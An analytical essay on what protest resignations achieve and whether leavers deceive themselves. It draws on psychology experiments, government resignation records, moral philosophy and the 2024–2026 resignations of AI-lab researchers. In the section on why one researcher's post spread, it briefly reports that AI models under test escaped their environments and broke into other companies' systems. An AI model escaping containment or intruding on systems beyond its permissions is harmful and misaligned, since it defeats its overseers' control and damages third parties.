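The tendency to underestimate how many people will agree to a request can also reverse when the request is in writing. Roghanizad and Bohns (2016), in *Ask in Person*, had students each ask ten strangers to complete a questionnaire. The 26 who asked face to face expected an average of 5.08 to agree, and 7.15 did. The 19 who asked by email expected 5.53 to agree, and only 0.21 did. In a second experiment, students asked people to edit a document for free. In person, they expected 4.43 out of seven to agree, and 5.43 did. By email,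 they expected 4.10, and 2.43 agreed.

The students correctly predicted that people would find it easier to refuse by email. Trust was lower by email (4.37 against 5.66 in person), though the students had expected no real difference. The second experiment is weaker evidence than the first, because a technician sent the emails from a fictitious address and only 44 of the 210 recipients completed the questionnaire. Roghanizad and Bohns resampled from those 44 to replace the missing responses, though they report that the raw data support the same conclusions.

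### Which task is closest to a public resignation

A public resignation resembles the email experiments more than the face-to-face ones. Most of the audience are strangers who read about it and can ignore it without embarrassment. The leaver also usually wants them to believe something, and awkwardness does little to persuade people. Someone who defaces a library book because refusing feels too awkward has not been persuaded that it is a good idea.

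Bohns and Flynn expect people to overestimate their influence when they have little, or when many other influences act on the same target. They cite experiments in which people who had a great deal of control over a computer timer underestimated it. A resignation letter usually competes with the organisation's reply, the reader's existing opinions and the day's other news. The email comparison is still imperfect, because an unsolicited request to fill in a 44-item personality questionnaire is easier to distrust than a former insider interviewed by a newspaper.

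The face-to-face results apply better when a leaver speaks to people individually, for instance by asking a colleague to confirm her account or a legislator to hold a hearing. They are also relevant to what she did before leaving. Bohns and Flynn suggest that employees who underestimate their influence may take a concern outside the organisation without first approaching managers and colleagues, or may never raise it. So a leaver could underestimate what she might have achieved by talking to colleagues and overestimate what she will achieve through the press. That is plausible, but lending a phone is a much smaller favour than changing a policy, and a manager with a budget to protect may find it quite easy to refuse.

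None of these studies measured leavers' own predictions of their impact. Bohns and Flynn argue that their findings apply to whistleblowers, but they have no data on what whistleblowers expected. It is not clear that anyone has compared protest resigners' predictions with what happened. A researcher would have to record the predictions before the resignation was announced, and ask leavers both how many people they thought would hear about it and how many would change their minds.

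## What protest resignations have achieved

There are records of what followed some protest resignations, and the longest run of cases comes from government. In 1975, the political scientist Edward Weisband and the law professor Thomas Franck published *Resignation in Protest*, a survey of officials who had left the executive branch of the US government during the twentieth century. They counted an official as a protester if he publicly criticised the government between six months before resigning and two years after, in a way that was "reasonably loud, clear, and, above all, attributable". Shapiro (1976), in *Book Review*, reports that only 8.7 per cent of the American resigners met this definition. Weisband and Franck also traced the resigners' later careers and compared them with those of people who resigned from British governments.

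| | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Resigners who protested publicly | 8.7% | 53.8% |
| Protesters who regained an equal or higher post | 3% | 45.2% |
| Quiet leavers who regained an equal or higher post | 20% | 41.7% |

Weisband and Franck attributed the contrast to Parliament. A British minister who resigns keeps a seat there, which provides a platform and a way back into office. An American cabinet secretary has neither, so Weisband and Franck proposed a constitutional amendment to fill the Cabinet with members of Congress.

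Shapiro doubted that such figures could support any firm conclusion. A protester might have stayed out of government because a new administration came in or because he had lost his taste for the work, and someone who left quietly might have been tired of Washington. People who left quietly also returned about twice as often in Britain as in the United States, so part of the gap between the countries is unrelated to protest. The comparison within each country is more informative. Americans who resigned publicly were much less likely to return than those who left quietly, while in Britain the two groups returned at almost the same rate.

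All of this concerns what happened to the people who resigned. Weisband and Franck thought a protest was good for democracy whether or not it changed the policy, so their survey is little help in working out how often protests changed policy.

### When resigning officials changed something

The strongest American example is probably the "Saturday Night Massacre" of October 1973. President Nixon ordered his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to fire Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. Richardson resigned instead, and so did his deputy, William Ruckelshaus. Shapiro credits the two men with helping to bring about Nixon's surrender of the White House tapes, the appointment of a new special prosecutor and the start of the House's impeachment investigation.

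He also gives some of the credit to Robert Bork, the solicitor general, who stayed. Bork too opposed firing Cox, but he carried it out and kept his job. He then kept the prosecution team running and appointed Leon Jaworski to lead it. Bork told a congressional subcommittee that Richardson and Ruckelshaus had both thought he should stay on if he fired Cox, to give the department some continuity. If Bork was right, the two men who left believed their protest would work better if someone stayed.

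Diplomats who resigned over wars have had much less effect. John Brady Kiesling, Ann Wright and John Brown left the US Foreign Service over the invasion of Iraq in 2003, and Matthew Hoh quit over Afghanistan in 2009. In *Resign or Remain*, the retired diplomat Robert Downes writes that nothing changed in either case. Josh Paul's resignation did not change the policy on Israel either. But Downes adds that the secretary of state had received at least three messages through the State Department's official channel for dissent, and the policy stayed the same, so Paul's failure is poor evidence that he should have stayed and objected from inside.

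Sometimes an official gets results just by threatening to resign. When the Reagan administration announced lie-detector tests for people with access to highly classified information, Secretary of State George Shultz told reporters that he would leave the minute he was told he wasn't trusted. Brown University recounts that the White House quickly backed down. Hirschman's theory would predict this result, but few officials are as hard to replace as Shultz.

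Resignations by junior officials can be effective when many leave together. The Institute for Government, a London think tank whose count of ministerial resignations goes back to 1979, finds the highest total under Boris Johnson. In July 2022, dozens of his ministers left within a few days and he announced his own resignation, complaining of a herd instinct. The ministers had an advantage over diplomats because they belonged to the party that could remove him.

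Large numbers of American officials have also resigned on principle. *Should We Stay or Should We Go* (Clark, 2022) counts more than a hundred in the first Trump administration. CREW's *Public servants with nearly 450 years of experience have resigned in protest* lists 72 who resigned publicly in the first months of the second. CREW, a watchdog group critical of Trump, treats these resignations mostly as a loss. For example, two acting heads of the tax agency resigned after refusing to hand over data on undocumented residents, which left the next decision to their successors. These counts suggest that Weisband and Franck were wrong to think protest resignation was dying out in the United States. But neither source gives the number who left quietly, so the counts can't be compared with the 8.7 per cent.

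Quiet leavers have occasionally achieved more than any of these people. Thomas Jefferson left George Washington's cabinet in 1793 without attacking the president in public, which would make him a quiet leaver by Weisband and Franck's test. Privately, he encouraged James Madison to answer the government's defence of its neutrality policy. He then led the country's first opposition party and eventually defeated, at the ballot box, the policies he had objected to. Shapiro uses the case to argue that a resignation has to be judged by its circumstances. The case also shows that a resignation's effects can take years to appear, since in 1795 Jefferson was still a private citizen on his farm.

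### Whether insiders' dissent changes public opinion

In the best-known statistical study of resignations and public opinion, *The corrective effect of ministerial resignations on government popularity*, Dewan and Dowding (2005) estimated how a minister's resignation affects a British government's popularity, though the study is not about resignations in protest. A simple comparison of polls would mislead, because the scandals that bring ministers down may also be the most damaging ones. They therefore used the minister's age as an instrument, a variable that affects whether a minister resigns but should not otherwise affect the government's popularity. They found that popularity rises after a resignation, once one allows for the harm done by the issue that caused it.

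The cases in this research are ones where somebody had seriously called for the minister to go, as Torun Dewan explains in an article on the defence secretary Liam Fox, so they don't show that protest resignations help governments. *The Impact of Individual and Collective Performance on Ministerial Tenure* (Berlinski, Dewan and Dowding, 2009) describes the 2005 result as a reason for prime ministers to fire people caught up in scandals. The departure of a tainted minister removes some of the problem, but when a minister resigns over a war, the government still has the war and gains a new critic of it.

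In Gita Subrahmanyam's figures for most of the period from 1945 to 2007, policy disagreements account for 68 of 123 British ministerial resignations, and scandals, errors and other reasons account for the other 55. A study of how protest resignations affect a government's popularity would therefore have plenty of cases, though some of those 68 ministers may not have criticised the government much in public when they left.

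Experiments on military advice come closer to the effect a protester hopes for. In *Listening to the Generals*, Golby, Dropp and Feaver (2013) surveyed 5,500 Americans in the summer of 2012 about possible uses of force abroad, and varied what they told people about senior officers' views. Hearing that the officers were opposed cut support by 7 percentage points, and hearing that they were in favour raised it by 3, according to CNAS's *Public Endorsements by Senior Military Influence American Attitudes* (2013). Golby, Feaver and Dropp (2018) found the same asymmetry in experiments with nearly 12,000 interviews, reported in *Elite Military Cues and Public Opinion About the Use of Military Force*. The officers' views seemed to affect support mainly by changing how legitimate a mission looked, and less by changing whether people thought it would succeed.

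A shift of 7 points is enough to matter in a close argument, and it suggests that insiders' dissent sways people more than their approval does. But participants answered just after reading about the opinion of "senior military leaders" as a group. In a real dispute, the public would hear about one officer, from one side, along with the government's answer, and many people would hear nothing. None of the experiments tested whether resigning has more effect than disagreeing alone.

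Two of these researchers nevertheless oppose resignation in protest by officers. Golby (2015), in *Beyond the Resignation Debate*, argues that it undermines civilian control of the military, and is concerned that the idea has become more popular. The share of veterans who agreed that a senior officer should resign in protest when given an unwise order rose from 27 per cent in 1999 to 59 per cent in 2014. Feaver (2017), in *Resign in Protest?*, writes that advocates of the practice exaggerate its benefits and understate its drawbacks. His criticism is of people who recommend resigning, not necessarily those who would have to do it, so it differs from the charge that resigners deceive themselves. General Martin Dempsey did not resign when retired officers, pundits and members of Congress urged him to in 2014, some of them claiming that even a private threat from him might change a bad policy.

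### Three warnings from AI laboratories

AI companies are a closer comparison, because several of their researchers have posted similar warnings on the same website when they left. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling very capable AI systems, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) puts the number of views of that post at 6.1 million. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril", and his post reached about 1 million views in 48 hours. Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. By the next evening, Mills reported more than 115 million views, and Forlini (2026) reported over 150 million the day after that.

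Coxon was 27 and much less prominent than Leike. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. In his post he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing towards self-improving superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities and can make itself more capable). He wrote that OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had but were racing anyway because they thought no rival would be as careful. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he added that AI's own developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before 2030, and that executives who sounded measured in the press had told him privately that they were afraid.

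Coxon was in effect making three claims, and his job gave him very different authority on each. He was a good witness to what his colleagues believed. He was a more limited witness to how the companies behaved, and he frankly told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He feared that it would, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. He was one informed person making a forecast about whether AI will kill people.

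Current staff confirmed the first claim almost at once. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), wrote that Coxon was correct and that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years above 10 per cent. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees were more concerned (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). A third researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

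These replies are strong evidence of what people at Anthropic think, but weaker evidence that the danger is real, because the four researchers had worked at the same company, where they would have heard much the same arguments. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes about the industry, goes further in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (2026). He thinks the atmosphere inside the leading laboratories distorts their employees' forecasts, and that having been right about AI's progress doesn't make them right about what comes next. He considers the chance of complete extinction too low to be worth discussing, though he takes AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons seriously. He also thinks Coxon acted in good faith.

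Others were more suspicious of Coxon's motive. Fortune (2026) noted that sceptics have long seen talk of extinction as a way for AI companies to make their products seem all-powerful, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. Coxon wrote that his post was "not a marketing stunt". A better answer was that he had given up all his shares by leaving two months before the six-month point at which Anthropic employees begin to own them. He told Mills that he therefore had nothing to gain from raising the company's value.

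He still owned shares in OpenAI, but this is weak evidence that he hoped to gain by embarrassing its rival, because he had attacked OpenAI in the same post and the remedy he discussed would have hurt both companies. His sacrifice makes it hard to believe that he was promoting Anthropic, but it has no bearing on whether his forecast was right.

The announcement was also less spontaneous than it may have looked. Coxon had arranged an exclusive interview with the *Wall Street Journal* before posting. Lambert suspects that Coxon also told AI safety groups in advance and asked them to spread the word, but offers no evidence and regards such coordination as normal. This planning shows that Coxon wanted people to notice, as anyone resigning in protest does.

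Forlini criticized him for not answering the most important question, which was what anyone should do about it. That criticism is not quite fair, since CTech's *"Gambling with our lives"* reports his argument that preventing a global race might eventually require extraordinary measures, including a temporary ban on improving what AI models can do. But that argument is still far from something a reader could act on.

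### Why one post travelled so much further

The more valuable evidence clearly did not get the larger audience. Leike was more senior than Coxon and described how OpenAI already behaved, while Coxon mostly worried about what Anthropic might do later. Yet Coxon's post had about 25 times as many views. Coxon's message was not new, either. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, had left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks, and has put the odds of an AI catastrophe at 10 to 20 per cent. According to Nolan, the typical machine-learning researcher in a 2022 survey gave a 5 per cent chance of human extinction or something similarly severe.

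Many commentators attribute the resignation's impact to the staff who agreed with him. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, found their replies more shocking than the resignation, since former employees had made such claims before. An unhappy former employee is harder to dismiss when the current head of the relevant team says he is right.

The summer's news had also made the warning more believable. In July, AI models being tested at OpenAI and Anthropic turned out to have escaped their test environments and broken into other companies' systems (Center for AI Safety, *AISN #78*). Marks cited incidents of this kind in his reply to Coxon, while Leike and Sharma had nothing comparable to cite when they resigned.

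Many Americans had also already turned against the industry, mainly over the data centres that run its models. Lichtenberg cites several trackers in which opposition became the majority view in February and March 2026. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey shortly before Coxon's post, 64 per cent of respondents said that building data centres rapidly was not a good thing, and 77 per cent worried about electricity prices. Lambert suggests that earlier warnings had less effect because the public was less receptive then.

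Each of these explanations is plausible, but an episode in July suggests that none of them is complete. More than 1,100 employees of the leading AI companies (Nolan says more than 1,300), including co-founders of Anthropic and OpenAI's chief scientist, signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development. They signed it after news of the escapes, when the public was already hostile, and the letter had far more insider support than Coxon had. Yet it attracted much less attention. Perhaps its wording was too cautious, since "deliberately pacing" is much less alarming than "kill all humans". One person giving up a job also makes a better story than a list of names.

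Chance may explain the rest of the post's spread. Lichtenberg draws on Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's work on "availability cascades", in which a claim seems more plausible the more often people come across it, so more people repeat it. In a related process, the information cascade, this could happen even among sensible people. Suppose each person has a private hunch about whether a warning deserves attention, and can see whether earlier readers passed the warning on but not why. If the first two pass it on, a third whose own hunch is against it may reason that two hunches outweigh one, and pass it on too. The fourth is in the same position, and so is everyone afterwards. An onlooker therefore learns nothing from the thousandth share about what that person privately thought. If the first two readers had happened to be busy that evening, the same post might not have spread.

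A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so Coxon's reach is no reason to believe him more or less than Sharma. The cascade explanation is hard to test because it fits almost any post that becomes popular, and nobody can rerun September 2026 with different early readers. The resignations are too few, and differ in too many ways, to show how much each cause contributed.

### Attention, opinion and policy

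A view only means that the post appeared on a screen. The total includes repeat views and views by people who shared the post to mock it, as well as views by people it convinced. To show that Coxon changed public opinion, a pollster would need to have asked the same question about catastrophic risk shortly before 8 September and again some weeks later. The surveys that Lichtenberg cites came before the post and asked about buildings and electricity bills. They show that Coxon had a receptive audience, but hostility to AI was already growing, which makes it harder to credit him with later hostility.

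Politicians reacted faster than they had to earlier warnings. Within about 48 hours, the Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister had called for an international treaty on superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders, who proposed a ban on superintelligence, was arranging a briefing for other senators the following week, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Lambert suspects that some politicians were just joining a popular cause. Even so, a researcher who had worked at the company for four months had helped bring extinction to the attention of senators from both sides.

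It is much harder to find a policy that Coxon caused. The chief executives of the leading AI companies called for a slowdown in the week after his post, and Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #81*, say their statements added to the surge of attention. But Anthropic had already asked for an "option to slow or temporarily pause" development in June (Center for AI Safety, *AISN #75*), and both companies had taken steps to pause some training after the summer's incidents. OpenAI added Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, to its board the day after Coxon posted, but companies usually take longer than a day to find and appoint a director.

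Headlines in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* record the start of talks between the United States and China on AI in September, an accord between six AI companies and the White House in October, and gains for candidates who favoured regulation in November's midterm elections. Coxon may have contributed to any of these, but they all have other likely causes, including the July incidents, a run of AI-assisted cyberattacks and the campaign over data centres. The temporary ban on improving AI models had not come by December, and Anthropic had gone ahead with its plans to sell shares to the public.

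The resignation certainly drew attention and fairly clearly provoked a political reaction. Nobody has measured whether it changed opinion, and any effect on policy is hard to separate from changes already under way. The person who resigned could easily credit the resignation with everything that happened that autumn, and the former employer could as easily claim that it achieved nothing.

### How much a leaver could have foreseen

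Lambert wrote that nobody, including Coxon, knew the post would spread so far. If that is right, it counts against the simple view that people who resign in protest overestimate the attention they will get. Coxon evidently expected some interest, since he arranged the interview, but he seems to have vastly underestimated it. However, Lambert was judging from outside, two days after the event. People also discuss Coxon's expectations only because his post succeeded, so the comparison leaves out anyone who expected to shake the industry and got 4,000 views.

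The uneven results also make it hard to identify a biased forecast. The three posts had roughly 1 million, 6 million and 150 million views, an average of about 52 million. If all three leavers had forecast that average, two would have been far too optimistic, but the three forecasts would have been correct on average. Most protest resigners may therefore be disappointed without having deceived themselves, just as most people who sensibly apply for a very competitive grant don't get it. To show bias, one would have to find that leavers expect too much on average, even when rare cases like Coxon's are included.

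The official cases suggest that a protest resignation is more likely to have an effect when someone with the power to act on it is willing to do so. Richardson and Ruckelshaus resigned when Congress was able and willing to act on their resignations, and Johnson's ministers belonged to a party that could replace him. The diplomats who left over Iraq were protesting against a decision the president had already made, and no one with the power to reverse it was waiting for their evidence. Someone considering resignation can find out beforehand whether such a person or body exists. Coxon posted eight weeks before an election in which AI was already an issue, which gave politicians a reason to respond, but no one could tell whether the winners would still be interested once they had to write a law.

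## The wish for clean hands

The diplomats who resigned over Iraq in 2003 were protesting against a decision that nobody was going to reverse, so a critic could suspect that they mainly wanted to keep their own hands clean. On this view, someone who resigns accepts a worse outcome to keep a good conscience, then comes to believe that leaving was better for the outcome too. Only that belief would be motivated reasoning. Someone who says that things will go worse without her and leaves anyway may be acting wrongly, but she has not deceived herself.

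Suppose the lift-brake engineer's firm has 1,000 faulty brakes in stock. If she stays and goes on refusing to sign for them, she can keep 250 out of buildings before the firm moves her to another job. If she leaves, her successor signs for all of them, and only a recall forced by the newspaper story would help. A recall would catch all 1,000, so leaving does more good than staying if the chance of a recall is above 25 per cent.

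She has very little evidence for estimating that chance. At 10 per cent, leaving keeps an average of 100 faulty brakes out of use, 150 fewer than staying would. At 40 per cent, it keeps out 400, or 150 more than staying. Her resignation letter could be the same in three different cases. In the first, she believes the chance is 10 per cent and leaves because she can't bear to take the firm's money, knowingly putting her conscience ahead of keeping another 150 faulty brakes out of use. In the second, the evidence points to 10 per cent, but she deceives herself into believing 40 because she wants to go. In the third, she had good reason to say 40 all along, perhaps because the same newspaper had forced other recalls, and the charge against her is false.

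### Conviction and responsibility

Discussions of whether it is wrong to put one's conscience first often start from *Politics as a Vocation*, a lecture by the German sociologist Max Weber (1919) that contrasts an ethic of conviction with an ethic of responsibility. Someone who follows the ethic of conviction does what is right and leaves the results to God, while someone who follows the ethic of responsibility answers for the results he could have foreseen, including those that come about through other people's failings. Weber complained that when a believer in pure conviction gets bad results, he blames the world or the stupidity of others, which would now be called self-serving bias.

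Brassard (2012) observes in *Max Weber and the Moral Dimensions of Politics as a Vocation* that Weber appears to favor responsibility for most of the lecture. Weber called the principles behind the two ethics irreconcilably opposed. But near the end he wrote with admiration of a mature person who feels responsible for the consequences and still reaches a point where, like Luther, he can do no other. Weber thought such people needed both ethics. He also guessed that nine in ten of the conviction politicians around him were windbags, but he gave no count and was speaking during a revolution he disliked.

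Weber's distinction between conviction and responsibility corresponds poorly to the choice between leaving and staying. An official may leave because he foresees that his presence will lend a bad policy credibility. Another may stay out of a conviction that one doesn't desert colleagues. The distinction is more useful for working out what a leaver has to defend. If Ana says that she would not work for the ministry whatever followed, nobody can refute her by showing that the policy got worse after she left. If she adds that her exit improved the policy, she has made a claim about results, and outsiders can fairly ask for evidence.

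### George and the weapons laboratory

The English philosopher Bernard Williams gave the best-known defence of refusing to take part. He was arguing against utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences for everyone's welfare. In Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), he described George, a chemist with a new doctorate, poor health and small children. According to God and the Good Life's *Bernard Williams, "Against Utilitarianism"*, George's wife has to work, and the strain is harming the children. An older colleague can get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare, which George opposes. If he refuses, the job will go to someone without his scruples, who will probably pursue the research with more zeal.

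Florida International University's *Lecture Supplement on Bernard Williams' "Against Utilitarianism"* records that Williams took utilitarianism to imply that George should accept the job. Williams doubted that this could be the right answer. A utilitarian holds George as responsible for what his rival will do as for what he does himself. Williams objected that this treats George's deepest commitments as just another preference, and requires him to drop them whenever other people's plans turn the total against them. George would then lose what Williams called his integrity.

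A utilitarian can reply that the people whom the weapons might kill have commitments too, and that George's integrity will not console them. This reply has some force, but it concerns what George ought to do. George has no false beliefs, and he knows that his refusal will probably speed up the research. He is therefore a clear case of someone who puts clean hands first without motivated reasoning.

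George also differs from people who resign in protest in that he has not yet joined the laboratory. Someone who has worked there for five years can stop contributing, but can't undo what she has already contributed. She may also have a veto, or junior colleagues who depend on her protection. Her leaving would harm others more than George's declining the job, and would do less to clean her hands.

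### When a good conscience is self-indulgent

People who refuse as George does can be accused of caring more about their own virtue than about anybody else. In *Utilitarianism and moral self-indulgence* (1976), Williams tried to work out when this accusation is fair. He thought that knowingly choosing the worse outcome on moral grounds was not enough to justify it. A man who gets himself killed doing what he takes to be his duty may be rash, but few would call him self-indulgent.

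On Williams's account, a person is self-indulgent when his concern for others turns toward himself. A generous person thinks about what somebody needs, while a self-indulgent one thinks about his own generosity and enjoys having expressed it. Similarly, a man might act foolishly because he loves the picture of himself as a great Tristan, rather than because he loves Isolde. Williams thought that this reversal changes what people do as well as how they feel. Ana will time her exit to help the people the policy harms if she cares about them, but she may leave on the day that makes the best story if she cares about being the kind of person who resigns.

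Williams held that a person with integrity acts from whatever she cares about most deeply and need not think about her integrity while doing so, which means that integrity is not itself a motive. He made a similar point about the phrase "not through me", which expresses a refusal but not the reason for it. The speaker might be afraid of contamination, too proud to let others force her to act, or revolted by what the act does to people. So when someone who resigns says "I won't be part of this", a critic can't conclude from that alone that she is being self-indulgent.

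The account has limits when applied to resignations. Williams said that it isn't at all easy to tell which motive is at work, in others or in oneself. He also excluded politicians and other public officials, because citizens trust them to get results, and getting results can involve acts that would be wrong in private life. This exclusion covers many of the best-known protest resigners, who may owe the public something that George does not.

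Williams also assumed it was beyond reasonable doubt that refusing would lead to the worse outcome. People who are thinking of resigning are seldom that certain, and he noticed that philosophers use such doubts to escape hard cases. Some opponents of utilitarianism suggest that the terrible act might not work anyway, while some utilitarians appeal to vague side effects. Both, he wrote, were "trying to find a consequentialist argument for some sentiment" that had nothing to do with consequences. The engineer who persuades herself to raise her estimate from 10 per cent to 40 is doing the same.

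### Protest that changes nothing

In *Symbolic protest and calculated silence*, first published in 1979, Thomas Hill (1991) defended protest that has no reasonable hope of changing anything as a way of dissociating oneself from a wrong. He also set out the hostile view that such protest looks foolish if it helps nobody and puts the protester at risk, and that the motive may be a self-righteous wish to be, or to appear, pure.

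Zheng (2020), in *#NotAllMen and #NotMyPresident*, explains the reasoning behind this kind of defence. Many philosophers think that members of a group can share the blame for an injustice the group commits, even if they did not personally carry it out. But blaming members who opposed the injustice would be unfair, so a member can escape blame by separating herself from the practice. On this view, resigning can change what a person is answerable for even if the policy continues.

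By Zheng's account, Hill thought dissociation required both sincere disapproval and an outward act that expresses it, and he found something self-righteous in repeatedly announcing that one is not like the others. He also held that symbolic protest counts as dissociation only where a person has no opportunity for genuine opposition. A diplomat who objects to a war that the president has already decided on may well meet this condition, but the engineer does not, because she could have held back 250 brakes. Although Hill was sympathetic to the wish for clean hands, his view does not excuse her for leaving a post in which she could have prevented harm.

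Other philosophers are stricter. Juha Räikkä, whom Zheng also discusses, thinks that opposition must be reasonably effective, not purely symbolic, to free anyone from blame. Howard McGary allows that a person may do the most good by keeping her membership and working "undercover" to reform the practice. If they are right, someone who resigns can't judge whether her hands are clean without estimating what her exit will achieve, which gives her a further reason to want a high estimate.

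Zheng complains that focusing on who is to blame distracts people from changing anything. She cites a Nixon-era bumper sticker that read "Don't blame me: I'm from Massachusetts", the only state that had voted against him. A resignation can have the same effect if newspapers write about the leaver's character and ignore the brakes. But her examples are mostly slogans, which require little from the people who use them and contain no new information. An engineer who describes a test result gives people something to act on, even if she mainly wanted a clear conscience.

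### Experiments on self-righteousness

Psychologists have measured some of the tendencies that the charge depends on, though not in people who resigned. In Epley and Dunning's *Feeling "Holier Than Thou"* (2000), people overestimated how generously they would behave but predicted other people's behavior fairly well. *The paradox of knowing* (Dunning, 2013) gives the figures. Before a charity drive, 83 per cent of students said they would buy a daffodil, and students expected 56 per cent of their peers to do so, but only 43 per cent bought one. In a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player can cooperate or betray the other, 84 per cent said they would cooperate. Participants expected 64 per cent of others to cooperate, and 61 per cent did. Epley and Dunning concluded that people know roughly how others behave but are unwilling to apply that knowledge to themselves.

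This suggests that someone who resigns in protest will probably overestimate how much principle influenced her decision. It is weaker evidence for the rest of the charge, because the students were predicting a generous act that many of them never performed, whereas she has resigned. The results apply more directly to the colleague who says he would resign if things got any worse, and to the columnist who is sure she would have resigned years ago.

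Self-serving bias may even lead some people to stay too long. Dunning describes an experiment in which a research assistant spilled a box of jigsaw pieces. Students predicted that they would be about 90 per cent likely to help, whether alone or in a group of three, but 50 per cent of those who were alone helped, and only 23 per cent of those in a group. An official who plans to stay and object at the decisive meeting is making a similar prediction, and the meeting will be full of people waiting to see what everyone else does. If the engineer overestimates her own nerve in the same way, she will hold back fewer than 250 brakes by staying, and leaving becomes a better choice than she thought.

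### Status, and outrage without an audience

Someone who resigns in protest might also want to look good to others. The philosophers Justin Tosi and Brandon Warmke define moral grandstanding as using moral talk to seek status. A grandstander may believe every word, so nobody can identify grandstanding from the words alone.

Grubbs, Warmke and colleagues (2019), in *Moral grandstanding in public discourse*, built a questionnaire to measure the motive for grandstanding and gave it to several samples, including one of 2,000 Americans. Some questions concern prestige, such as whether respondents think their moral beliefs should inspire others, and some concern dominance, such as whether they speak up to make opponents feel ashamed. On a scale from 1 to 7, prestige scores averaged 4.0 to 4.6 and dominance scores 2.4 to 2.6. People who scored higher on either reported more arguments and broken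 friendships over morals and politics. In the four studies that tested this, the two scores explained 5.7 to 10.8 per cent of the variation in such conflict beyond what personality explained.

So ordinary people admit to a moderate wish for moral prestige, and there is no obvious reason why leavers would lack it. But the questionnaire doesn't easily distinguish a grandstander from someone who agrees with Hill. One item in the prestige score is that it is important to share one's moral views even if doing so helps no one, and a person who resigns in symbolic protest would agree with that on principle. People reported their own motives, and the bias blind spot makes such reports unreliable. They were also describing talk, which takes much less sacrifice than giving up a job.

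*Signaling when no one is watching* (Jordan and Rand, 2019) gives a reason to think that reputation may play a part in the same anger even when a person feels it alone. In an online game, one player received 30 cents and could share half with a stranger. Another player then rated, from 0 to 100, their outrage at someone who had kept it all. Everyone was anonymous, so nobody could gain a reputation by condemning selfishness. Only some of the people who rated their outrage also had a chance to share money themselves.

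Across seven experiments with 8,440 people, average outrage was 35.2 among those who had no chance to share money and 30.2 among those who had the chance. Jordan and Rand propose that sharing shows decency better than anger does, so people who can share have less need to show it through anger. Because reputation usually matters in daily life, people react out of habit as though it always does. Those who had kept their own money may also have felt awkward about condemning someone else for doing so, though Jordan and Rand report some evidence that this does not fully explain the difference.

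The difference of 5 points is only about a sixth of a standard deviation, and the offence was keeping 15 cents. Still, the result suggests how an office might make people angrier. If Ana's job gives her no way to help the people the policy harms, denouncing it may be the only way left to show that she is decent. Jordan and Rand found the same pattern when people could pay to punish the selfish player, but mainly among those who tended not to think things through, whereas most people think hard before resigning.

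The anger may still be deserved. *Punitive but Discerning*, which reports eight later studies with 15,472 Americans, found that concern for reputation can lead people to punish in doubtful cases but does not make them less sensitive to how doubtful the case is.

### "Narcissism moralized"

The closest evidence about real dissenters comes from interviews. For *Whistleblowers* (2001), C. Fred Alford talked with whistleblowers and spent time in their support groups. He called their motive "narcissism moralized". According to the blog post *yes i am moral narcissist* (2009), he dropped the usual clinical meaning of narcissism, which includes exploitation and lack of empathy, and compared whistleblowers to Gandhi and Martin Luther King. He thought that they "dread living with the corrupted self more than they dread living in isolation". Alford's whistleblowers could not do what most people do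 when they fall short of their ideals, which is to lower the ideals a little and keep working.

A person's dread of being corrupted by an act need not be the self-concern that Williams criticized. She can feel corrupted only if she already believes the act is wrong, and she may believe that because of what it does to others. Her dread would then come from caring about them. It becomes self-indulgent if she would be just as content for someone else to do the same harm out of her sight.

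Alford also found that nearly all whistleblowers, when asked why they did it, said they had no choice. *Whistle-blower narratives*, his essay on this "choiceless choice", explains that they meant they could not have done otherwise, not that they had necessarily acted on impulse. Weber would have recognised the sentiment. It also bears on the charge, because a person who felt unable to do anything else was probably not comparing outcomes, and has no need to claim that hers was the best. But saying "I had no choice" can also relieve dissonance, and a colleague with a mortgage might say the same about staying.

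These interviews can't show how common the motive is. People who join support groups have usually suffered for what they did, often through retaliation, and have more need of an account in which the suffering was unavoidable. Someone who reported a fraud, won, and went back to work would have little reason to attend. Alford also didn't compare the whistleblowers with people who saw similar wrongdoing and kept quiet, some of whom may have dreaded corruption just as much. And whistleblowers who wanted to keep their jobs differ from people who chose to give theirs up. Alford's work establishes that some dissenters speak openly of protecting the self, but not that they misjudged the results of their dissent.

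### Could anyone tell the motives apart?

Someone who resigns only to keep her hands clean has no need for publicity, so one might expect her to leave quietly. Going public would then suggest that a leaver cares about the outcome, but it would also suit one who wants admiration. Leaving quietly makes vanity a less likely motive. It also gives up most of the leaver's chances of changing anything, which fits a concern only with her own part in the wrong. But Jefferson left quietly and went on to defeat the policies he had opposed, so a quiet exit doesn't rule out caring about the outcome.

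A large sacrifice is better evidence, though mostly against greed. Coxon's forfeited equity makes it unlikely that he left for money. Williams thought that a sacrifice leaves less room for self-indulgence but still leaves some, since a person can enjoy seeing herself as a martyr. In the philosophy of dissociation, a large sacrifice also shows how firmly someone has separated herself from a group, so we would expect one from a person who badly wants clean hands.

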